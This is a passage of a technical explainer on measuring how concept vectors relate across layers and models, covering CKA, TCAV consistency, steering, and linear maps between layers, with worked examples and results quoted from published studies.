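To summarise how similar two concepts are over a range of layers, it is better to compute the cosine at each layer and average the cosines than to average each concept's vectors first and take one cosine. The two methods can give different answers. Suppose "cat" is (1, 0) and "dog" is (0.8, 0.6) at one layer, and the next layer reverses the second axis, so "dog" becomes (0.8, −0.6). The cosine is 0.8 at both layers, but the averaged vectors, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0), have a cosine of 1.

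Averaging each concept's vectors across layers before comparing concepts makes no sense in a network without a residual stream, because the axes of different layers are unrelated. In a residual stream one can add the vectors, but the resulting similarities include products of "cat" at one layer with "dog" at another. The later layers, where vectors are longer, also dominate the average unless the vectors have been scaled to the same length.

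The two conventions gave results that differed by a factor of about eight in Kocielnik and colleagues' data. They argue that averaging nearly perpendicular vectors destroys the relationship between two directions that turn together, but perpendicularity alone would not do that. If all vectors have length 1 and every vector at one layer is perpendicular to every vector at another, the products across layers vanish and the cosine of the averages equals the average cosine. The difference may instead come from using absolute values. Cosines of 0.5 and −0.5 at two layers have an average absolute value of 0.5, but they cancel if the vectors are averaged first. If the cosines often changed sign between layers, the relations within layers were less stable than the absolute values make them appear. Plotting the signed cosines would show whether this happened.

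### The arrangement of emotions

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared the arrangement of 171 emotion concepts across layers of the company's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories, subtracted the mean over all emotions, and removed the axes along which emotionally neutral texts vary most. They did this at 14 evenly spaced layers in the central part of the model, computed a table of cosines between the emotions at each layer, and then took the cosine between every two tables. Because the mean over emotions was subtracted, the entries of each table average close to 0, so the cosine between two tables is nearly a correlation.

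The tables were similar across most of the layers, particularly from the early-middle to the late ones. Sofroniew and colleagues show this in a heatmap without printed values. The similarity is unlikely to be due to chance. At the layer they used most, two principal components accounted for 26 and 15 percent of the variance, so D is at most 11, and the CKA baseline for 171 concepts with that spread is below 0.07.

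A vector can keep its place in the arrangement, such as "terrified" between "panicked" and "nervous", while the texts that activate it change from layer to layer. In one test, a user reported taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of a painkiller and feeling great. The "terrified" vector distinguished the safe dose from the dangerous one only in later layers. In another test, "happy" and similar vectors responded about equally to "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion in early layers, but by the late layers their response to the negated version had dropped to almost zero. Detecting such changes requires the comparison of responses described in the previous section.

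The arrangement may also come largely from the words themselves. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) repeated the analysis on Gemma-2-27B, a model not trained as an assistant, using 205,200 new stories. The arrangement held across a broad range of later-middle layers, but much of it was already present in the token embeddings, before the first layer. The exception was arousal, the difference between intense emotions such as outrage and quiet ones such as nostalgia. Sofroniew and colleagues also expected that simple word embeddings might show a similar structure. Because the residual stream carries the embeddings forward, the arrangement should show some stability across layers even if later layers add nothing about emotions.

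The pattern differs between models. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) found a V-shaped layout of emotions, with neutral ones at the point and positive and negative ones along the arms, in nearly all layers of Gemma-2-9B but not in the early layers of Mistral-7B. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used linear CKA to measure the change from layer to layer in two smaller models, with the same 171 emotions but only nine stories for each. In Gemma-4-E4B, no pair of layers scored below 0.73. In Apertus-8B, layers 2 to 11 were almost identical to one another, the arrangement changed over the next ten layers, and layers 22 to 31 formed another stable group. The lowest score between any two Apertus-8B layers was 0.33 with stories written by Apertus and 0.58 with stories written by Gemma.

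These scores probably include some agreement unrelated to emotions. Averaging nine stories per emotion leaves in incidental details of plot and vocabulary, which make the layers look alike because the same stories were used at every layer. One could test this by computing one layer's table from half of the stories and the other layer's from the other half. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the arrangement does not depend on the stories, since both collections gave similar patterns of CKA between layers. That doesn't follow, because each collection could produce a different arrangement that is equally stable across layers. Comparing the two collections' tables at the same layer would show whether the arrangement depends on the stories.

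Van der Ben and colleagues' results also illustrate that a high CKA reveals little about any single axis. In the first half of Gemma-4-E4B, the first principal component of the emotion vectors corresponded closely to valence, the difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions. With the stories from Apertus, this correspondence fell to nearly zero by layer 18, while CKA stayed high throughout. They infer that the information about valence was still present but not along a consistent axis.

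A simpler explanation is that two principal components swapped order. In the four-concept example, suppose the axis separating animals from vehicles has strength 1.1 and the size axis has strength 1 at one layer, and these strengths are swapped at the next. The first principal component then switches from animals and vehicles to size, but CKA between the layers is 0.98. Checking whether valence moved to the second or third component at layer 18 would distinguish a swap from a real loss of valence.

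### Testing the measures

None of these scores has a correct value that one could look up. Researchers therefore test the measures on networks that they have reason to consider similar or different. The most extensive test is *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 24 measures on 14 network architectures for images, text and graphs (networks of linked items such as citations). It has six tests, each with its own definition of similarity:

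| Test | What a good measure should do |
|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | Score two networks as less similar the more their accuracy differs |
| Output difference | Score them as less similar the more their individual predictions differ |
| Random labels | Separate networks trained on correct labels from those trained on partly or fully random ones |
| Shortcuts | Separate networks by how reliably an artificial clue gave away the answer in training |
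| Augmentation | Separate networks by how much their training data was distorted |
| Layer distance | Give lower scores to layers that are further apart in one network |

The table below gives the results for the four measures above on a BERT language model and a ResNet18 image network. Each cell lists BERT's result first.

| Test | RSA | CKA | SVCCA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | −0.23 / 0.06 | −0.06 / 0.36 | −0.08 / 0.29 | −0.14 / 0.21 |
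| Output difference | 0.44 / 0.12 | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.21 | 0.40 / 0.24 |
| Random labels | 0.48 / 0.75 | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.49 / 0.72 |
| Shortcuts | 0.47 / 1.00 | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.36 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 0.61 / 0.98 | 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.61 / 0.40 | 0.52 / 0.71 |
| Layer distance | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.64 / 0.20 | 0.99 / 0.55 |

The rows for accuracy, output and layer distance contain rank correlations, for which 0 is chance. The other three rows show how well a similarity measure separates pairs of networks trained alike from pairs trained differently. In these rows, perfect separation scores 1, and chance is the share of pairs trained alike. For example, with two groups of five networks, 20 of the 45 pairs are trained alike, so chance is 0.44.

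No measure did well on all three kinds of network. Over all tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image networks and 11th for graph networks. The Procrustes distance always ranked in the top half, while SVCCA ranked 22nd of 24 for image networks. The last row matters most for comparing layers, and RSA and CKA are the safest choices on that test. However, the test assumes that layers are less similar the farther apart they are. Klabunde and colleagues took care that skip connections did not violate this assumption in their networks, but a measure would lose points for correctly detecting that a later layer had returned to an earlier arrangement. All six tests also compare activations for inputs, often thousands of them, and the measures have not been ranked on a few dozen concept vectors.

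The accuracy test follows Ding and colleagues, who in 2021 proposed judging a measure by whether it detects changes that affect how well a classifier can use the representation. They compared CCA, CKA and the Procrustes distance, and the Procrustes distance did well overall. One weakness of CKA in such tests is that it barely changes when axes with little variance are removed. If a layer has two axes with variances of 9 and 1, deleting the weaker one leaves a CKA of 0.99 with the original, even if a classifier needs that axis. In ReSi's accuracy test, however, the Procrustes distance did worse than CKA for ResNet18, with a correlation of 0.21 against 0.36, and neither measure had a significant correlation for BERT.

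Davari and colleagues warned in 2022 that CKA is sensitive to outliers. A point far from the others dominates the dot products in the formula. Layers A and B from the earlier example have a CKA of 0.47, but adding a fifth concept at (20, 0) to both raises it to 0.99, even though the other four concepts haven't moved. A single unusually long concept vector can have this effect. Scaling all vectors to the same length removes that source of outliers, and leaving out one concept at a time shows how much the score depends on each.

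## Testing whether vectors from two layers have the same effect

Adding a concept vector to a layer's activations changes what every later layer computes. One can therefore compare the vectors for "striped" from two layers by adding each at its own layer and checking whether they change the network in the same way. The two layers can differ in width and axes because the comparison is made entirely in the later layer.

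### When two vectors are consistent

Nicolson and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. Let f be the part of the network that converts an activation a at the earlier layer into the activation at the later layer. The vectors v₁ and v₂ are layer-consistent if

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

for every input. Adding v₁ early must have exactly the same result as adding v₂ late.

This can fail even for a single neuron. Most image networks apply the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. If we add 1 before the ReLU, an activation of 3 becomes 4 and the output rises by 1, but an activation of −2 becomes −1 and the output stays at 0. To have the same effect, v₂ would have to be 1 for the first activation and 0 for the second, so no single v₂ works for both.

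Nicolson and colleagues prove which functions f allow consistent vectors, assuming that f is smooth enough to have a derivative:

1. Rearranging the definition gives f(a + v₁) − f(a) = v₂, where the right-hand side is the same for every a.
2. Taking the derivative with respect to a removes the constant v₂ and leaves f′(a + v₁) = f′(a). The slope of f therefore repeats after every step of v₁.
3. A repeating slope consists of a constant average, M, and a ripple that cancels out over each step. Integrating gives f(a) = Ma + b + g(a), where g is periodic, meaning that g(a + v₁) = g(a).

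An example is f(a) = 2a + sin(2πa). A step of 1 raises f by 2 from any starting point. A step of 0.5 raises it by 1 from a = 0 but lowers it by 1 from a = 0.25.

Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that a network would contain a periodic function whose period happens to match a CAV. However, a function that is constant along v₁ also counts as periodic. Suppose f leaves the first neuron unchanged and applies a ReLU to the second. This f is nonlinear, yet (1, 0) at the earlier layer is consistent with (1, 0) at the later one. The theorem restricts the network only along v₁, so the network can be arbitrarily nonlinear in other directions. In a residual stream, for example, layers that ignore a direction pass it on unchanged. Few directions in a trained network are likely to be ignored completely, so it is more useful to measure how far two vectors are from being consistent than to test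 whether they are exactly consistent.

The definition is also stricter than necessary if only the output matters. Two vectors can differ at the later layer and still shift the final activation in similar directions, as the steering vectors trained by Sinii and colleagues did.

### The consistency error

Nicolson and colleagues measure the failure by the consistency error,

|f(a + v₁) − (f(a) + v₂)|,

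with both vectors scaled to about 1 percent of the average activation length at their layer. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they took a CAV for "striped" as v₁. For v₂ they tried an ordinary "striped" CAV from the later layer and four comparisons:

| Comparison | How they obtained v₂ |
|---|---|
| Optimised CAV | Adjusted a "striped" CAV step by step to minimise the error |
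| Projected CAV | Passed v₁ itself through f, as if it were an activation |
| Random CAV | Trained a classifier to separate two sets of random images |
| Random direction | Drew every entry at random |

The optimised CAV had the lowest error, but that error was still above zero. Different starting points led to nearly the same error, so a much better vector probably doesn't exist. The shift that v₁ causes at the later layer must therefore vary between images. The ordinary CAV's error was between those of the optimised CAV and the random vectors, so it was related to the effect of v₁ but wasn't the best match for it. The projected CAV also had a nonzero error, as one would expect if f does not preserve addition.

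A CAV can be clearly better than a random vector and still be a worse match than no vector at all. Suppose the shift caused by v₁ and the vector v₂ both have length 1, and the cosine between them is c. The error is then √(2 − 2c), which is 1.41 for unrelated vectors and 1.18 for a cosine of 0.3. Adding nothing at the later layer gives an error of 1. Nicolson and colleagues also varied the length of v₂ from zero to twice the standard length. The lowest error was not much below the error at the standard length, though the difference was larger for ordinary CAVs than for optimised ones.

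Part of the ordinary CAV's error may come from how it is computed. A CAV is a reading direction, but the test uses it as a writing direction. In the earlier four-image example, multiplying the first neuron's output by ten changed the reading direction from (1, −1) to (0.1, −1). If f is this multiplication, adding (1, −1) before f has the same effect as adding (10, −1) after it. The cosine between (10, −1) and (0.1, −1) is only 0.20, so the two CAVs fail the test even though both detect the concept perfectly. The difference-in-means vectors, (1, 0) before f and (10, 0) after it, pass exactly. Repeating the experiment with difference-in-means vectors would show how much of the error remains.

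Nicolson and colleagues suspect that consistency error also arises because CAVs from different layers represent different components of a concept. As evidence, they started from images of random noise and changed the pixels to increase the dot product between the activation and a CAV. For "car", the CAVs from earlier layers produced box-like shapes, and those from later layers produced recognisable sections of cars. These images are suggestive, but they don't measure how much of the error comes from such differences.

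### Contradictory TCAV scores

The TCAV score is a coarser measure of effect because it measures only how often a small step along the concept vector makes a class more likely. If two vectors were consistent for small steps, a step along either would change the class score by the same amount, so their TCAV scores would be the same.

A concept's scores at different layers can contradict each other. For the class "solid red squares" in the artificial Elements images, the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next. An object cannot be both a cross and a square, so the positive score is more suspicious. In the ResNet-50, "striped" had a positive influence on the classes "tiger" and "leopard" at the last layer tested but no clear influence at earlier ones. The classifiers behind the "striped" CAVs were at least 96 percent accurate at every layer,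 so poor detection doesn't explain the difference.

To count such disagreements, Nicolson and colleagues define a layer consistency score,

|2p − 1|,

where p is the share of layers whose TCAV score is above the average for random CAVs. The result is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the influence and 0 if they are evenly split. A value of 0.5 means that a quarter of the layers contradict the rest.

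| | Elements | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of class and concept | 690 | 96 |
| Mean consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Share at or below 0.5 | 23% | 14% |
| Share equal to 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

The ImageNet figures cover the last eight testable convolutional blocks. If a coin toss decided the direction of the effect in each of the eight layers, the mean score would be 0.27, so the layers agree far more than chance would predict. But testing a single layer still carries a real risk of reaching a conclusion that results from other layers would contradict. The score also doesn't reflect the size of an effect, so a layer just above the random average counts as much as one far above it.

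The two scores contradict each other because the later CAV doesn't point in the direction that a step along the earlier CAV moves the later layer's activations. The CAVs may represent different aspects of the concept, or one of them may be a poor estimate of the concept's direction. The contradiction doesn't mean that the network reverses the concept's influence between the two layers. A step along the earlier CAV reaches the output only through the later layer, so its effect on the class is the same at whichever layer one measures it.

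*E-TCAV* (2026) provides evidence for the second explanation. It found that the choice of classifier largely determines how much TCAV scores vary, both between layers and between repeated runs. One method, SignalCAV, gave higher agreement between layers and less variation than the others. The usual remedy for variation between runs is to average the TCAV scores from several random sets of negative images, as *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes. Averaging makes the score at each layer more stable, but it can't correct a method that returns the wrong direction every time.

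### Training the layers to agree

*GCAV* (He, Sinha et al., ICCV 2025) proposes replacing the separate CAVs with one global vector per concept, built in three stages.

First, a small network for each layer compresses that layer's CAVs into codes of equal length, 4,096 numbers for two of their three models. A matching decoder turns a code back into a vector at the layer. Second, they align the codes by contrastive learning, which pulls some pairs together and pushes others apart. For a code z, the loss is

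−log [ e^(cos(z, z⁺)/τ) / ( e^(cos(z, z⁺)/τ) + Σ e^(cos(z, z⁻)/τ) ) ].

Here z⁺ is the code of the same concept at another layer, each z⁻ is the code of a random CAV, and τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes near from far. A second term keeps each code close to its original. Third, an attention module, which learns how much each layer's code should contribute, combines the codes into the global vector. The decoders convert this vector back into one vector per layer, and the training minimises

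3 · Var(s₁, …, s_L) + (1 − cosine),

where s₁ to s_L are the TCAV scores at the L layers. The cosine compares each decoded global vector with the vector decoded from that layer's own aligned code.

These are the results for the class "zebra", with means and standard deviations taken across layers:

| Network and concept | Mean before | Mean after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
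|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, striped | 0.783 | 0.699 | 0.185 | 0.042 |
| GoogLeNet, zigzagged | 0.647 | 0.503 | 0.232 | 0.027 |
| GoogLeNet, dotted | 0.463 | 0.373 | 0.218 | 0.019 |
| ResNet50V2, striped | 0.593 | 0.597 | 0.073 | 0.050 |
| ResNet50V2, zigzagged | 0.578 | 0.597 | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| ResNet50V2, dotted | 0.470 | 0.479 | 0.063 | 0.046 |

The scores vary much less across GoogLeNet's layers, and "striped" now scores further above "zigzagged". In ResNet50V2, where the layers already agreed fairly well, the change is small, and "striped" and "zigzagged" now have the same mean.

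The obvious objection is that the training rewards low variance, so low variance afterwards is no evidence that the concept really has the same influence at every layer. A useless vector that scored 0.5 everywhere would have no variance at all. He and colleagues ran into this problem themselves. When they removed the terms that keep the vectors close to the originals, the scores collapsed to about 0.5 at all layers. Their other settings for "striped" and "zebra" in GoogLeNet show the trade-off:

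| Weight of variance to closeness | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TCAV | 0.783 | 0.185 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.820 | 0.192 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.841 | 0.172 |
| 3 to 1 (the setting they chose) | 0.699 | 0.042 |

With equal weights, the scores vary almost as much as for ordinary CAVs. They become stable only when the variance term dominates, and by then the mean has moved towards 0.5, the score of a random vector. The variance term is part of the fusion stage. Leaving out that stage raised the standard deviation for "dotted" to 0.297, above that of ordinary TCAV, while leaving out the alignment stage raised it only to 0.052. Most of the agreement therefore seems to come from directly training the scores to agree.

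Another weakness of the contrastive stage is that its negatives are random CAVs. Nothing in the loss therefore pushes "striped" away from "zigzagged" or any other concept, and only the closeness terms keep the concepts distinct.

He and colleagues regard high scores for "dotted" at some GoogLeNet layers as spurious, since zebras have no dots. They may be right, but the network could be using a dotted pattern at those layers, and nobody knows the correct score for a zebra. The classes in Elements determine which concepts should matter, so one could check there whether the global vector moves the scores closer to the right answer or only closer to each other. One could also compute the consistency error of the decoded vectors, which the training does not minimise directly.

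He and colleagues also claim that the global vector resists manipulation. They altered the "dotted" example images so that their activations at one GoogLeNet layer resembled those of striped images. The ordinary TCAV score for "zebra" at that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the score with the global vector rose only from 0.38 to 0.49. However, the average score over all layers with the global vector rose more, from 0.37 to 0.53. Sharing one vector may have spread part of the disturbance to other layers.

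For now, improving the estimate of each layer's direction seems safer than training the directions to agree. If the scores still differ when the estimation method is sound, the difference may be a real property of the network, and using a single global vector would hide it.

### How one concept influences another

A concept at an early layer can also contribute to a different concept later on. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024), map such contributions as a graph. They take images of one class, divide them into regions by clustering the activations, and then group similar regions into concepts at each layer. This needs no labelled concepts. The graph's connections come from an extension of TCAV in which a later concept takes the place of the class:

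S(x) = −∇|f(a) − q| · v.

Here v is the CAV of the earlier concept, q is the centre of the later concept's cluster, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the earlier activation a. If S(x) is positive, a small step along v brings the later activation closer to q. The published formula lacks the minus sign, but the explanation beside it is correct only with one. The weight of the connection is the share of the later concept's image regions for which S(x) is positive.

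In a VGG16 network's graph for "tow truck", a concept for wheels and another for asphalt both feed into "wheel on the road" at the next layer. The wheel concept is similar in meaning to the later one, but the asphalt concept is much less so. A strong connection is therefore evidence of influence, not similarity. Like the TCAV score, the connection's weight does not measure the size of each effect, so a weak but consistent contribution can receive the maximum weight.

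To check the weights, Kowal and colleagues averaged them along all paths from a concept to the class, and showed the network only the image regions that belonged to the concept. Concepts with higher average weights tended to produce higher class scores in both VGG16 and a vision transformer. Across 50 ImageNet classes, early layers had many weakly connected concepts, and late layers had fewer, more strongly connected ones. The last layer usually had about two, one for the object and one for the background.

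The graph can help trace a mistake to its source. When a ResNet-50 classified a tricycle as a rickshaw, its connections led back to the tricycle's collapsible hood, which the network had weighted heavily from an early stage.

### Separable but without effect

All the concept vectors above come from layers where a classifier can detect the concept, but adding a vector at one of these layers may not change the output. For example, if a concept shifts activations by (1, 0) and the later layers use only the second entry, a classifier can detect the concept perfectly, but adding (1, 0) does not change the output.

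*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested this in Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer language model. Each prompt had a one-token answer, such as "France" for "Paris is the capital of". For each group of prompts, Billa chose a target answer and computed a difference-in-means vector between prompts with that answer and the rest. Adding the vector at early layers did not change the probability of the target answer, although a trained linear classifier was more than 93 percent accurate at every layer.

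That accuracy may be less impressive than it sounds, because only 74 of 620 arithmetic prompts and 3 of 348 analogy prompts had the target answer. If the classifier's task was to separate these from the rest, always guessing "not the target" would have been right 88 percent of the time in arithmetic and 99 percent in analogies. Billa also trained a small nonlinear network to recover the exact answer from a layer's activation, and its results are stronger evidence. In arithmetic, it was right 88 percent of the time at layer 18, out of about 256,000 possible tokens. The information was clearly present, though perhaps not along a single direction.

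The logit lens, which applies the model's unembedding matrix to an intermediate activation as if it came from the last layer, was a better predictor of steering. Billa measured how often the top-scoring token was the correct answer. In arithmetic, this share was 0 percent at layer 18 and 69 percent at layer 23, where steering worked best. Across 24 matched concepts in five models, a concept's highest share at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect. Part of this correlation is trivial, because concepts that the lens never detects also have no steering effect. Without those concepts, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models but stayed at 0.84 or above in the larger ones. The lens is also biased towards late layers, where a vector can act on the next token almost directly. Billa found that steering refusal, which involves more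 than one token, worked at the middle layer of another model.

Later layers can also undo a change. In *Stories in Space* (2026), adding a classifier's weight vector at a single layer shifted the classifier's reading there, but the shift disappeared within a few layers and the model's behaviour didn't change. When vectors were added at a range of layers, the effect reached the output. Since these vectors were reading directions, the effect of adding a difference-of-means vector might have lasted longer.

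The best layers for detection and steering also differ in other models, by varying amounts. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found them 7, 10 and 9 layers apart in three multimodal models, although detection accuracy and steering effect were still moderately correlated across layers (0.36 to 0.55). In the speech models of *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), the rank correlation between accuracy and effect was almost exactly 0 for speaker gender in Whisper and 0.64 for speaker age in HuBERT, where the two best layers were adjacent.

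Separability is more useful for predicting which concepts can be steered. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared 36 datasets and found that steering worked better when the examples with and without a behaviour were well separated along the difference of means. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern across several model families, but notes that the evidence is only correlational. These results are compatible with Billa's because they concern separation along the steering vector itself, whereas a trained classifier can use any direction in the layer, including one that the rest of the network doesn't use.

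## Translating a concept vector from one layer into another

A plain cosine between "striped" at layer 5 and "striped" at layer 20 assumes that both layers use the same axes in the same way. One can drop that assumption by translating the early vector into the later layer and taking the cosine there. The translation requires a layer map, which predicts the later layer's activation y from the earlier layer's activation x:

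y ≈ Mx + c.

M is a matrix with one row per axis of the later layer and one column per axis of the earlier one, and c is a constant vector. Adding a writing direction v to x changes the prediction by

(M(x + v) + c) − (Mx + c) = Mv,

so Mv is the translated vector and c plays no part. A real network seldom responds to v in exactly the same way for every input, so M can only describe an average response. The usual ways of choosing M average over different things and can give different translations.

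### Four ways to choose the map

The simplest choice is the identity, M = I, which leaves the vector unchanged. It needs no data, and comparing vectors from two layers with a plain cosine uses it implicitly. It only makes sense if the two layers have corresponding axes. Layers within one model do, because they share a residual stream, but layers of separately trained models don't. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained copies of a 12-layer language model that differed only in their random seeds, and used their unembedding matrices to align pairs of copies. The concept directions of two copies were still about 90 degrees apart at every layer, no closer than chance.

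A rotation (or reflection) Q allows the axes to turn. To fit one, run the same inputs through both layers, subtract each layer's mean, and store the activations as the rows of X and Y. The best Q minimises

Σ_i |Q x_i − y_i|²,

and this Procrustes fit has an exact solution. The singular value decomposition splits the matrix YᵀX into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation:

YᵀX = U S Vᵀ.

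Leaving out the stretch S gives Q = U Vᵀ.

A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so it cannot describe a layer that amplifies some axes more than others. Suppose the true map is M = diag(2, 1), which doubles the first axis and leaves the second unchanged. If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, the best-fitting rotation is the identity. It maps the vector (1, 1) to itself, but the true map sends it to (2, 1), which points about 18 degrees away.

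The fit also needs more inputs than the layer has axes, because otherwise part of the rotation is arbitrary. The concept vectors themselves are unsuitable for fitting for the same reason. A rotation can map any twenty perpendicular vectors of equal length exactly onto any other twenty, whatever concepts they represent. Vectors for unrelated concepts in a wide layer are nearly perpendicular, so a rotation fitted to them would match them closely even if the concepts were paired incorrectly.

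Least squares removes the restriction to rotations. It minimises

Σ_i |y_i − M x_i − c|² + α |M|²,

where α sets the strength of a penalty on large entries. For centred activations the solution is

M = YᵀX (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹.

This map can stretch and mix axes and connect layers of different widths. However, a map between two layers of width 4,096 has almost 17 million entries, so fitting it takes many thousands of inputs, and one has to choose α using held-out inputs. The penalty also shrinks vectors along directions in which the inputs vary little. If the total squared variation along a principal component of X equals α, vectors along that component come out at half the length they would have without the penalty. The translated vector for a concept that rarely occurs in the fitting texts can therefore be close to zero.

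For difference-in-means vectors, the error of a linear map has a simple form. Let r be the part of y that the map fails to predict, and let r̄₁ and r̄₀ be its averages on inputs with and without the concept. Averaging both sides of y = Mx + c + r gives

d_later = M d_earlier + (r̄₁ − r̄₀).

The translation is exact if M's average error is the same with and without the concept. If the layers in between compute something new about the concept that M cannot derive from x, it appears in the last term.

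A map fitted by least squares captures correlations between layers, which may not reflect what the network does with a vector. Suppose an early activation at the word "goal" represents only the word, and later layers add the topic "football" from the rest of the sentence. Because "goal" often occurs in texts about football, the map would turn the "goal" direction into a mixture of "goal" and "football". But adding the "goal" direction to an activation in a text about careers would not make the rest of that text about football.

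The network's own derivative avoids this problem. The Jacobian ∂y/∂x is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which later axis i changes when one increases earlier axis j slightly. Averaging it over N inputs gives the map

J = (1/N) Σ_n ∂y/∂x (at input n).

Computing the average derivative of one layer with respect to another requires the model's weights and a sample of inputs. The result describes only the effect of small changes, and opposite effects cancel in the average. If y = |x| and x is positive as often as negative, the average derivative is 0, although y changes with x for every input. Multiplying the average derivatives of two successive layers also doesn't generally give the average derivative across both. If the first layer has a slope of 2 for half the inputs and 0 for the rest, and the second has a slope of 0 for that first half and 2 for the rest, each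 average is 1 and their product is 1, but the combined slope is 0 for every input.

Even when y depends only on x, least squares and the average derivative can give different slopes. Let y = x³, where x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The values of y are then also −1, 0 and 1, so the fitted line has a slope of 1. The derivative, 3x², is 3, 0 and 3, which averages 2. The fitted slope describes how y differs between actual inputs, while the average derivative describes the average effect of a small change in x. If x has a normal distribution, the two slopes are equal by Stein's lemma.

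Activations in transformers are far enough from normal that the least-squares matrix and the average derivative differ substantially. Oskin compared the two for the output of single layers and found a cosine of 0.44 between them. The cosine was 0.98 on artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. The comparison leaves out the copy of x that the residual stream carries past the layer, and including it in both maps would probably bring them closer together. Least squares is the more natural choice for translating a difference of means, since that is a difference between actual inputs, while the average derivative is more natural for predicting what a small steering vector will do.

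### Reading directions move by a different rule

A translated reading direction w′ should give the later activation the same score that w gave the earlier one. If y = Mx and M has an inverse, then x = M⁻¹y and

w · x = w · (M⁻¹y) = ((M⁻¹)ᵀw) · y.

So w becomes (M⁻¹)ᵀw, by the rule that Yao and colleagues state for any change of axes. With M = diag(2, 1), the two rules work out as follows:

| | Earlier layer | Each by its own rule | M applied to both |
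|---|---|---|---|
| Writing direction | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Reading direction | (1, −1) | (0.5, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Dot product | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Adding the writing direction at the earlier layer leaves the detector's score unchanged. The same is true at the later layer if M translates the writing direction and the inverse transpose of M translates the detector's direction. If M translates both, adding the writing direction raises the score by 3, so the detector falsely appears to have become sensitive to the concept. The two rules are the same when M is a rotation, because a rotation equals its own inverse transpose.

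A fitted M often has no inverse, for example when the layers differ in width. One can then fit a second map in the opposite direction, x ≈ Ny + c′, and translate the reading direction to Nᵀw. However, N does not exactly undo M. If x and y are single numbers with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the fitted slope is 0.5 in both directions, whereas the inverse of 0.5 is 2. With many axes, the fit shrinks vectors by different amounts along different axes, so it can change a vector's direction as well as its length, and the dot product in the table would no longer be exactly 0.

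*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) reduces this mismatch by training both maps together, with a penalty on the error that remains after an activation goes through one map and back through the other. The maps connect smaller and larger models of the same family. When activations were sent from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium and back, GPT-2 small's loss (the error of its next-word predictions) rose by less than 1 percent. Sending activations one way and finishing the computation in the larger model gave a loss of 3.08, close to the smaller model's 3.07 and clearly worse than the larger model's 2.77. This is consistent with the fact that a linear map cannot add information that the source layer lacks.

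The two rules also apply to sparse autoencoders, where each feature has one direction for detecting it and another for rebuilding the activation. Chen and colleagues translate the detecting directions with the reverse map and the rebuilding directions with the forward map. This is equivalent to translating an activation into the smaller model, running the autoencoder there and translating the result back.

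### A test of the two rules

In November 2026 Sadeghi and Becker published a direct test of both rules. Their maps connect three language models (LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B) rather than layers of one model. They fitted penalized least-squares maps to 12,800 neutral texts, then translated directions for truthfulness and sentiment, which they had not used to fit the maps. As controls, they translated both detectors and steering vectors with the wrong rule, and detectors also with a rotation.

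These are five of the twelve combinations of concept and model pair. The detection columns give the translated detector's performance above chance as a share of the target model's own. The steering columns give the effect of the translated difference-of-means vector relative to the effect of the target's own vector.

| Concept and pair | Detection, reading rule | Detection, writing rule | Detection, rotation | Steering, writing rule | Steering, reading rule |
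|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA to Qwen | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Truthfulness, LLaMA to Gemma | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma to LLaMA | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA to Gemma | 0.86 | −0.10 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Sentiment, Gemma to Qwen | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.07 |

Steering worked better with the writing rule than with the reading rule in all twelve combinations. For detection, using the writing rule made results much worse mainly when Gemma was the target. The forward map into Gemma probably stretches axes that dominate Gemma's difference-in-means vectors but hardly help to detect the concept, so a detector translated with it puts its largest weights on those axes. The table for diag(2, 1) shows the same effect on a small scale, with the writing rule giving the reading direction a weight of 2 on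 the stretched axis instead of the correct 0.5.

The rotation preserved detection about as well as the reading rule in ten of the twelve combinations, and did worse only when translating sentiment into Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker did not steer with rotated vectors, so the control covers only detection. It shows that a rotation can be good enough for detectors even between models with different training data and designs.

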